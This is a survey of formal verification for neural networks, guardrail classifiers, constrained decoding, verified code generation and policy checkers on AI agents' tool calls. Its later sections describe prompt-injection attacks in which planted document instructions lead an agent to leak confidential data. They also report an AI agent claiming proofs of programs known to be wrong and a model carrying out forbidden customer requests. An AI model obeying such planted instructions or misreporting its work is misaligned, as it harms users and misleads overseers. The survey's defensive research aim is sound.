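Teuber and colleagues tested the combination on a standard problem in which networks advise an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another. They proved that the networks were safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. Other scenarios were unsafe, and for these the tool listed every region of counterexamples. A counterexample of this kind shows that the network left the permitted range. This doesn't always lead to a collision, because the range may exclude some harmless actions.

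### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

**SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)**

With exact arithmetic, a larger input to the function never gives a smaller output. But when the program uses 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof that the mathematical function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

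Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which varies between machines. During the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They had not noticed this in earlier years, and they published a second set of scores that allowed for an error of one millionth.

Software verifiers can in principle solve this problem, because they analyse the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. A more practical solution at present is a network verifier that accounts for rounding in its bounds, such as the competition entry PyRAT.

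### Bugs in the verifier

A proof about a network can be trusted only if the verifier is correct, and some verifiers give wrong answers. One set of 50 competition problems tests for this with a hidden counterexample in every problem, so none of the properties holds. The verifiers CORA and NeuralSAT nevertheless reported proofs for 18 and 12 of them, respectively, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

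Verifiers also disagreed on the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. A tool called NNV reported proofs for 190, but α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 19. In the scores that allowed for rounding, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Kaulen and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

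Another solution is to verify the program that checks the network. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this for a program that certifies the robustness of individual outputs. For each pair of classes, the program uses a number L that limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input changes. If the input moves by at most ε, the difference changes by at most εL. The program certifies an output if the top score leads every other score by more than the εL for that pair.

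Suppose the top score leads by 3 and L is 5. If the input can change by up to 0.5, the lead can shrink by at most 2.5, so the class cannot change. If the input can change by up to 0.7, the lead could shrink by as much as 3.5, so the program does not certify the output.

The program calculates L by multiplying together upper limits on how much each layer can stretch a distance. ReLUs never increase distances, so they don't increase L. The program does this calculation once for each network, and certifying an output then takes only one comparison per rival class. The drawback of this fast method is that L may be much larger than necessary, in which case the program fails to certify many robust outputs.

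Tobler and colleagues wrote and verified the program in Dafny. It is based on an earlier, unverified certifier by Klas Leino and others, in which they found three flaws that an attacker could exploit:

- **Small weights:** They took a network that recognises handwritten digits, repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This barely affects the true value of L, but the certifier calculated a far smaller one. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues then changed the network's answer on 8,682 of the images it had certified, using changes within the supposedly safe limit.
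- **Tied scores:** The certifier approved any output whose scores were all equal, although the smallest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output.
- **Rounding:** If the weights were tiny, the certifier rounded L down to 0 and treated the network as robust to any change.

The earlier certifier also estimated L with a method that does not guarantee an upper bound, so even a correct implementation could have been unsound. The verified program uses a method that guarantees one, and it calculates with exact fractions. But its theorem assumes that the network also computes exactly, so it does not cover rounding errors in the network itself.

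### Proofs about a learned filter

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how verification can apply to a text filter. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The designers generated variants of a sentence by adding typos, changing words and rephrasing. They then drew the smallest box containing the numbers for all the variants and asked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly. It did for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and misclassified at least one point in each of the other 647.

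Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply a similar idea to guardrail classifiers that contain much larger language models. Such a classifier has two parts. A transformer turns the text into an activation x, which is a list of d numbers. A final layer then calculates a harm score between 0 and 1:

**score = σ(w·x + b)**

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

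Kezins and colleagues verify only the final layer. They collect the activations of known harmful prompts, draw a box around them, and ask whether every point in the box gets a score above the threshold. If the box allows the i-th number to range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible value before the sigmoid is:

**z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b**

The worst point in the box takes the lower limit for each number with a positive weight and the upper limit for each number with a negative weight. The numbers can vary independently within the box, so minimising each term minimises the weighted sum. The sigmoid is increasing, so this point also has the lowest score. If that score exceeds the threshold, so does the score of every other point in the box.

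For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b = 0, the first number is between 1 and 3, and the second is between 0 and 1. The worst point is (1, 1), where the sum is 1 and the score is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the whole box passes. If the first number could go down to 0, the worst point would be (0, 1), a counterexample with a score of about 0.27. Because there are no ReLUs between the box and the score, the calculation needs no search, only one pass through the d numbers.

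### The toxicity experiment

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups of people. For each classifier, they tried a single box around all the activations and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly, and applied the same rotation to the weights so that the scores didn't change.

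They also used two thresholds: a balanced one, which gives the best trade-off between missed harm and false alarms on 100 toxic and 100 benign test prompts, and a cautious one, which is low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts. Every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample at both thresholds, even for the Llama classifier, which had classified 98.5% of the test prompts correctly.

For the single boxes, this result was certain before anyone applied the formula, because some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. A box around all the activations includes that prompt's activation, so it must contain a counterexample. The experiment shows that the classifiers miss some toxic prompts, but so does running them on the 10,000 prompts.

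Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probabilistic model, which describes the harmful activations as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. If a cluster has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the value before the sigmoid follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. A standard formula then gives the share of the cluster above the threshold. The table compares this calculated coverage with the share of the 100 toxic test prompts that each classifier caught:

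| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Test prompts caught, balanced threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% |

The coverage figures are exact for the fitted clusters, but they guarantee nothing about real prompts unless the clusters describe those prompts accurately. The large differences for BERT and Llama suggest that the clusters fit poorly or that the 100 test prompts were unrepresentative. BERT reached 100% at the cautious threshold, but the classifier then flagged 59 of the 100 benign test prompts.

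### Whether the box represents harmful text

The counterexample given by the formula is a corner of the box, where every number is at its lower or upper limit. There may be no text that produces this activation. The box contains a continuum of points, and most of them are unreachable because only finitely many prompts of a given length exist. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot turn a counterexample back into text. They cite the low-scoring toxic prompts as evidence that the failures are real, but those prompts produce other points in the box and do not show that any text produces the corner.

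A successful proof would not have this problem. If every point in the box scored above the threshold, the classifier would flag every text whose activation falls inside, regardless of which points real text can reach. The proof's value would depend on how much harmful text has activations inside the box.

Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on 100 others. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the new toxic prompts. Several smaller boxes together contained at most 28%, but also more benign prompts than the single box did. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new toxic prompts, but also many benign ones.

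Much of the Llama result may come from the number of dimensions. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, and a new prompt falls outside the box if even one number is outside its range in the 9,900 earlier prompts. For any one number, the chance of this is about 0.02%. If the numbers were independent, about 44% of new prompts would fall inside the box.

An attacker could also look for wording that moves a harmful prompt's activation out of the box, where the proof does not apply. The prompts used to build the boxes did not include other kinds of harm, such as instructions for building weapons, so a proof about the boxes would cover such prompts only if their activations happened to fall inside one.

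## Checking generated text and code

A computer can decide exactly whether a text follows a data format or whether a program compiles. A guardrail can check requirements like these while the model is still writing, and steer it away from an invalid result instead of rejecting the result at the end. Nobody knows a similarly exact test for whether a text is harmful.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Constrained decoding limits which token may come next. The specification is a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts, and a program called a parser tracks where the text so far stands in those rules. Each token takes four steps:

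1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including an end marker that finishes the text.
2. The parser works out which tokens leave a text that can still become valid. It permits the end marker only if the text is already valid.
3. The software masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to 0, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software draws one of the remaining tokens at random and adds it to the text.

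Suppose the grammar permits only "pay" followed by a space and a whole number from 1 to 100, and every token is a single character. After "pay 1", the model may write any digit or stop. After "pay 10", it may write another 0 or stop. After "pay 12", it can only stop, because any further digit would take the number above 100.

The proof that the output is valid works by induction. The empty text can be extended to a valid one, and each permitted token preserves this property. The parser permits the end marker only after a valid text, so any finished output is valid. The proof assumes that the parser is correct and that at least one token is permitted at every step, but it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, explain that a permitted token always exists if the vocabulary includes each character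 the grammar needs as its own token.

However, the guarantee applies only if the model reaches the end marker. Systems usually limit the length of an output, and a text cut off at the limit may be invalid, for example because a list has no closing bracket. It may also be valid by accident. If the limit cuts off "pay 100" after "pay 10", the result satisfies the grammar but pays the wrong amount. The filter should therefore reject any text that has no end marker, even if it looks valid.

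Masking cannot make the model finish, because "the text eventually ends" is a liveness property. If the grammar allows any number of spaces between two items, the model could keep writing spaces forever.

The method also needs access to the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's did not provide them, so outside developers could not apply a mask to those models.

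### How masking distorts the output

Suppose the model in the payment example is about to write 120. After it writes "pay 12", the mask permits only the end marker, so the filter releases a payment of 12, which is valid but may have had almost no probability under the model. The mask depends on whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not on how likely the model is to write a valid text after that token.

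Masking tokens that cannot lead to a valid text can greatly change the relative probabilities of the valid texts. Suppose a model's first token is *a* with probability 0.9 or *b* with probability 0.1. After *a*, the model's continuation is valid only 1% of the time, and after *b* it is always valid. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both, and 90% of the outputs start with *a*. Without the mask, only about 8% of the model's valid outputs would start with *a*.

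Now suppose the model writes 1,000 texts without a mask, and the software discards the invalid ones. About 900 texts start with *a*, and 9 of them are valid. The other 100 start with *b*, and all are valid. Only 9 of the 109 valid texts, or 8.3%, start with *a*. In general, the correct probability for a token t is:

**P(t)·c(t) / Σ P(t′)·c(t′)**

Here P(t) is the model's own probability for t, c(t) is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to write a valid text after t, and the sum covers every possible next token t′. Masking treats c(t) as 1 whenever it is above 0.

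Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the effect on a real model, Mixtral. They asked it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1, the share fell to 30%, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

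### Grammar-aligned decoding

Discarding invalid texts gives the correct probabilities, but it takes about nine attempts per valid text in the example with *a* and *b*, and far more for a long program in a strict grammar. Calculating *c* exactly is impractical too, because *c* depends on every possible continuation.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, samples only texts that satisfy the grammar and improves its estimate of c with each one. It starts with c = 1 for every permitted token, as masking does. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and lowers c to account for the probability of the tokens the mask ruled out. If every invalid continuation after *a* fails at the very next token, one sample starting with *a* is enough to lower c(*a*) to 0.01. The next sample then has an 8.3% chance of starting with *a*.

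Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them, provided that the model is extremely unlikely to write extremely long texts. In tests with a small model, they drew 2,000 samples for each problem. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. But convergence can be slow, and on a problem where it was, ASAp produced a correct program 69 times and masking 363 times.

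In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate c in advance. For each grammar, they have the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask. They then train a much smaller model to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether a text will turn out valid. During generation, their tool, SHIM, multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

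On average, a standard measure of distance from the correct probabilities was four to five times smaller with SHIM than with masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The small model is not part of the trusted base, because SHIM only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the mask already permits, so a bad prediction can make the text worse but not invalid.

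*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place, much as developers train a network through a projection layer.

### Enforcing types

A grammar rules out only a small share of the mistakes in generated programs. When Mündler and colleagues had language models write TypeScript code, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, such as using a number where the program needs text.

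In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. The function `parseInt` expects text, so closing the bracket here would be a type error, although the grammar allows it. The model could still avoid the error by continuing with `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. The filter therefore cannot reject `num` and has to work out whether any continuation would produce the required type.

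Ordinary type checkers work only on complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues answer this question by searching a graph in which each point is a type and each arrow is an operation that turns one type into another. If a path leads from "number" to "text", the filter allows the operations along it and masks the others.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) proves that every program finished under its method is well typed. The proof is for a simplified language, which the paper then extends to a large part of TypeScript. In tests on models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method more than halved compilation errors. The remaining errors presumably came from unfinished programs or gaps in the implementation. When the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the number of correct results rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%, since a well-typed program can still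 do the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that well-chosen constraints help small models more than large ones.

The same paper describes ChopChop, a framework that extends constrained decoding to properties of a program's meaning, and another method that calls a solver during generation. Stronger specifications are harder to enforce this way, because the filter must decide whether a half-written program can still be completed correctly. No algorithm can decide this for every partial program when the specification is "the program sorts any list". A developer can avoid this decision by letting the model finish the program and then requiring a proof that it is correct.

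### Why a small checker can validate a huge proof

In proof-carrying code, an untrusted author supplies both a program and a proof, and the user runs a trusted checker on the proof.

Suppose a program goes through a list of payments and adds each one to a running total only if the new total would be at most 100. The total then never exceeds 100, however long the list is. To prove this, it is enough to show that the total starts at 0 and that if it is at most 100 before a payment, it is at most 100 afterwards. For a complicated program, finding a suitable property to track through each loop can take a long search, but the checker does not have to repeat that search.

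A formal proof breaks an argument into steps, each of which applies one of a small set of logical rules to earlier results. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows its rule. It can stay small because a longer proof needs more checks but no new rules. If the model makes a mistake in any step, the checker rejects the proof. The model can therefore find a proof by any method, including guesswork, without becoming part of the trusted base.

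Lean, the proof checker, works this way, with a core program called the kernel that checks every step. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for the Rust programming language, instead turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. This saves the author from writing out many steps, but the solver is a large program and the user has to trust its verdict. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, whereas nobody can recheck a Verus result outside Verus. (They work for Asymptotic, a company that built a verifier based on Lean.)

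The user must also check that the proof is about the right claim. Serbanuta and colleagues let their AI agents fill in only the proof, and reject the result if a single character of the theorem or the translated program has changed. They also reject any proof that contains a gap or adds assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports on an AI agent that verified programs without a fixed sequence of stages. The agent claimed to have proved 98% of the correct programs, but also 98% of programs known to be wrong. No sound proof can show that a wrong program meets a correct specification, so the proofs of the wrong programs were either flawed or proved something other than that. A language model that simply judged the programs made the opposite mistake, rejecting 56 of the 103 correct programs while accepting only 2 of the 103 wrong ones.

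### How often models succeed

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the model has to do. DafnyBench is one of the easier ones. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), it provides finished programs and specifications, and the model only has to restore missing hints for the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best score on DafnyBench rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

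On that paper's own benchmark, models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found different obstacles in each language. In Verus, models struggled to write valid syntax, and in Lean they often cited theorems that do not exist.

*VeriContest* (2026) contains 1,006 problems from programming competitions and tests models on code, specifications and proofs separately. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code from a description in 97.51% of cases, but a correct specification in only 57.16%. Given the specification and the code, it produced an accepted Verus proof in 13.82%. It did all three from the description alone in 6.76%.

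A few months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for every problem in a slightly earlier version of this benchmark. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. It could submit each proof up to 40 times and read the error messages between attempts, but 71% passed the first official check.

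The two results are not directly comparable because the earlier models had only one attempt and no feedback, so Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. The model may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. This is strong evidence that current models can prove short competition programs correct when someone else supplies the specification, but it does not show that they can do the same for large software systems.

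The Lean proofs also depend on the translation from Rust, which has been checked less than the proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original program's. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. The team reviewed or checked another 211 and found no errors, leaving 138 that were not individually checked.

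### Weak and missing specifications

This Dafny method returns the larger of two numbers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The two "ensures" lines are the specification. Without the second line, a method that returned 9 for the inputs 2 and 5 could pass. With neither line, Dafny would still check that the method finishes and causes no errors such as division by zero, but not that the answer is right.

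*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) found that specifications are often missing. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On a standard set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" line, which states what a program's result must satisfy. The 99.1% is therefore not the share of programs proved correct. The original method's instructions did not ask for an "ensures" line.

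Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which accepts a program only if its "ensures" lines refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.48% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.82% on another. Vempaty and colleagues treat these failures as a rough measure of how well the specifications matched the requirements, but caution that a failure alone does not show that the specification was at fault.

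A specification can also be correct but omit a practical requirement. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. Only 6 of those solutions passed the original tests, while 44 exceeded the time limit and 2 used too much memory. The proofs did not cover running time or memory use.

Testers can detect a weak specification by running it on known right and wrong answers, as the VeriContest benchmark does. For example, a specification for the Max method is too weak if it accepts 9 as the answer for the inputs 2 and 5. Testing cannot reveal a missing requirement that none of the test cases involve.

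### Translating ordinary language into logic

Most rules exist only in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them before a computer can check them. Language models can do this well when the wording is clear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates sentences into a form of temporal logic and reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of examples. The filtering removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Real policies also contain ambiguous sentences, which a company cannot leave out.

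Automatic checks catch only some errors in translating sentences into logical formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) rejects formulas that it cannot parse, that nothing can satisfy or that everything satisfies. These checks caught 28.4% of the errors. The other 71.6% were formulas that passed the checks but differed in meaning from the original sentence. A solver cannot detect such an error from the formula alone, because the formula does not contain the intended meaning.

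### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a guardrail that applies this approach to chatbots. A company supplies a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules, and the guardrail checks whether the chatbot's answers follow from it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the system, which they call ARc, works:

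1. A language model translates the document into logical rules, which people can then review and correct.
2. Three language models separately translate each question and answer into premises and a conclusion. In the default setting, ARc proceeds to a verdict only if all three translations agree.
3. A solver compares the result with the rules. The answer is valid if the conclusion follows from the rules and premises, and invalid if it contradicts them. If both the conclusion and its opposite are possible, the solver gives an example of each.

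One of their examples is a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the admission fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no.

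The visitor can afford the price by using credits. Without credits, the price is $37.50 less 40%, plus $10, which is $32.50 before tax and $35.75 after it. That seems to confirm the chatbot's answer. With credits, the price is $37.50 less 25%, plus $10, or $38.125. The visitor can buy $15 worth of credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. The solver found this case, but two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

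### Where the errors come from

The solver's verdict is reliable for the formulas it receives, apart from bugs in the solver. The guardrail can still approve a wrong answer if a language model has mistranslated the policy or the answer. Comparing three translations reduces this risk, but all three models may mistranslate a sentence in the same way. The comparison also does not detect mistakes already in the translated policy.

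An and colleagues found such a mistake when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy states near the beginning that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later part lists exceptions. The translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the solver reasoned correctly from the wrong rule, and ARc reported that the situation described was impossible.

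*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that uses a solver to check whether a text follows the user's instructions. The system wrongly approved 23 texts, each time because the language model had altered the text while passing it to the checker. A designer can prevent this error by having an ordinary program copy the text to the checker.

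### What the 99% figure means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In a more detailed paper, An and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, tested ARc on 563 questions and answers about public documents, using their own unpublished extension of an existing dataset. They ran each item three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the translated policies beforehand.

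ARc wrongly approved an answer in 10 of its 1,689 decisions, which An and colleagues report as 99.4% "soundness". This is a measured rate, not soundness in the strict sense. A guardrail would score 100% by approving nothing, and 67% by approving everything, because two thirds of the answers were correct.

The other figures are much lower. ARc approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%. Of the 179 answers it approved, about one in 18 was wrong. The table compares it with three other methods on the same data:

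| Method | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were right | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Language-model judges that must all agree | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistent answers | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| LINC, which also translates into logic | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% |

An approval from ARc was therefore only slightly more reliable than one from the judges, which approved more than twice as many correct answers. But ARc shows which rules led to its verdict, so a person can check them. An and colleagues argue that low approval rates are acceptable in regulated industries, where a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to an employee. In a separate test on policies from six businesses, a language model revised rejected answers using ARc's feedback, and the share that ARc classified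 as valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

Correcting the translated policy also helps. After several hours of human work on the Ryanair policy, the share of correct answers that ARc approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test after the corrections included only 18 answers that ARc should have refused, which is too few to show that wrong approvals are rare. An and colleagues also held out only about a third of the tests, so the people making the corrections may have had access to the rest.

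## Checking an agent's tool calls

Amazon's guardrail has to translate an answer into logic before it can check it, and a bad translation can lead to a wrong verdict. A filter on an AI agent's actions can often avoid this step. Agents act through tools, which are ordinary programs that send emails, search files or change records. The language model may plan in free-form prose, but nothing happens until it writes a tool call, which names one action and gives a value of a fixed type for each argument:

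```
send_email(to: "sam@example.com", body: "Here are the figures ...")
```

The program that runs an agent receives each tool call as data and can check it before executing it. The check only has to determine whether the call is acceptable given everything that has happened so far, which is enough to enforce many safety properties in the technical sense.

### From a proposed email to a refusal

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that has to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary to the user. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and tries to email the outsider. Their system, FORGE, handles the email in five steps:

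1. The agent proposes the call, and FORGE intercepts it before the email program receives it.
2. FORGE looks up the policy, which is a set of Datalog rules.
3. It checks the state. FORGE keeps a graph of earlier messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to every later event it may have influenced. Arrows lead to the email from both the supplier's document and the confidential file.
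4. It applies the rules. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, and if no rule gives a verdict, the developer's default applies.
5. The email does not go out. The agent receives structured feedback about the denial and can continue with the task.

The policy denies an external email if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data:

```
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
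tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
```

Two similar rules define has_secret. Together the rules trace influence through any number of intermediate messages and agents. But the graph records anything that may have influenced the email, so once the agent has read both files, the policy also blocks an external email that contains only public information.

Amazon's Cedar could also refuse this email, but the surrounding program would have to trace the influences and supply the result with each request.

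For a given set of facts, evaluating Datalog rules always ends with a single verdict. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the code that intercepts actions, the code that builds the graph, and the monitor that applies the rules all work correctly, and that the policy expresses what the user wants. If a policy calls a trained classifier, the verdict also depends on that classifier, which can err. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's data, FORGE blocked attacks about as well as an established method that tracks where labelled data may flow, and agents completed substantially more of their tasks with FORGE.

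### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for rules about sequences of calls. One rule allows a shop's customer-service agent to call the tool that shows an order's details only if the agent has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.

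Agent-C keeps a record of every call, its output and the relevant data held by the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether the record could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If the solver finds that it could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, Agent-C combines this check with constrained decoding and backs up only to the start of the call. With commercial models, it has to prompt the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message for the model.

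Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the record compliant, and that a run satisfies all the rules if it reaches an ending that Agent-C has approved. The second theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error. For example, an agent may open a file and stop before closing it, even though a rule requires it to close every file it opens. Agent-C then reports an error, but the file stays open. The proofs also rely on the solver and the functions that read the tools' data working correctly.

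The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy. In the table, conformance is the share of retail tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility is the share that it also completed correctly:

| Model | Guardrail | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
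| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. AgentSpec is a rule language whose rules each have a trigger, a condition and a response. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves. They note that such systems cannot refer to data held by the tools. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but its conformance was only 79.3%.

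The 100% measures conformance to the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote in Agent-C's language, based on the benchmark's policy. If they left out or misread a requirement, an agent could break the policy and still conform to the rules. Some rules require the customer's approval, which they represent with an extra tool that records it. If the agent calls this tool without asking the customer, the recorded calls satisfy the rule even though the customer never agreed.

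Utility counts only tasks completed without a violation, so Qwen3-32B could not have scored above 37.7% without a guardrail, however many tasks it finished. Its utility rose to 53.3% with one, so it completed more tasks within the rules, but not necessarily more tasks overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 rarely broke the retail rules, and their utility rose by only 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points.

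Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these tasks without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds to complete an ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail.

### Proving the checker in advance

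Agent-C calls a solver during the conversation. A developer can instead prove the checking code correct before deployment and then run it like any other program.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes this code. The user states a rule in ordinary language, such as "no emails to addresses outside the company". The model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions on what must be true before the function runs and what must be true of its result. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the first conditions hold, the result satisfies the second. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

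The proof covers the function but not the arguments it receives. At run time, another language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in arguments such as the list of recipients. The instructions for this step include an example in which the text asks for an email to alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", and the expected list contains dona@example.com, an address that does not appear in the text. If the agent sends the email to Dona's private address instead, the verified function has checked an address that the agent did not use.

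The proof seems to have contributed little to security in VeriGuard's tests. On a benchmark with four types of attack, an average of 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A language model that judged whether each action followed the policy also stopped every attack. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the formal verification step was added. The agent did complete more of its tasks with VeriGuard (63.3%) than with the judge (40.2%).

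On a separate benchmark about what different users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o blocked 99% of the forbidden actions, and 91.3% of the actions it blocked were forbidden. It can miss forbidden actions and block allowed ones despite the proof, because one language model writes the conditions and another fills in the arguments.

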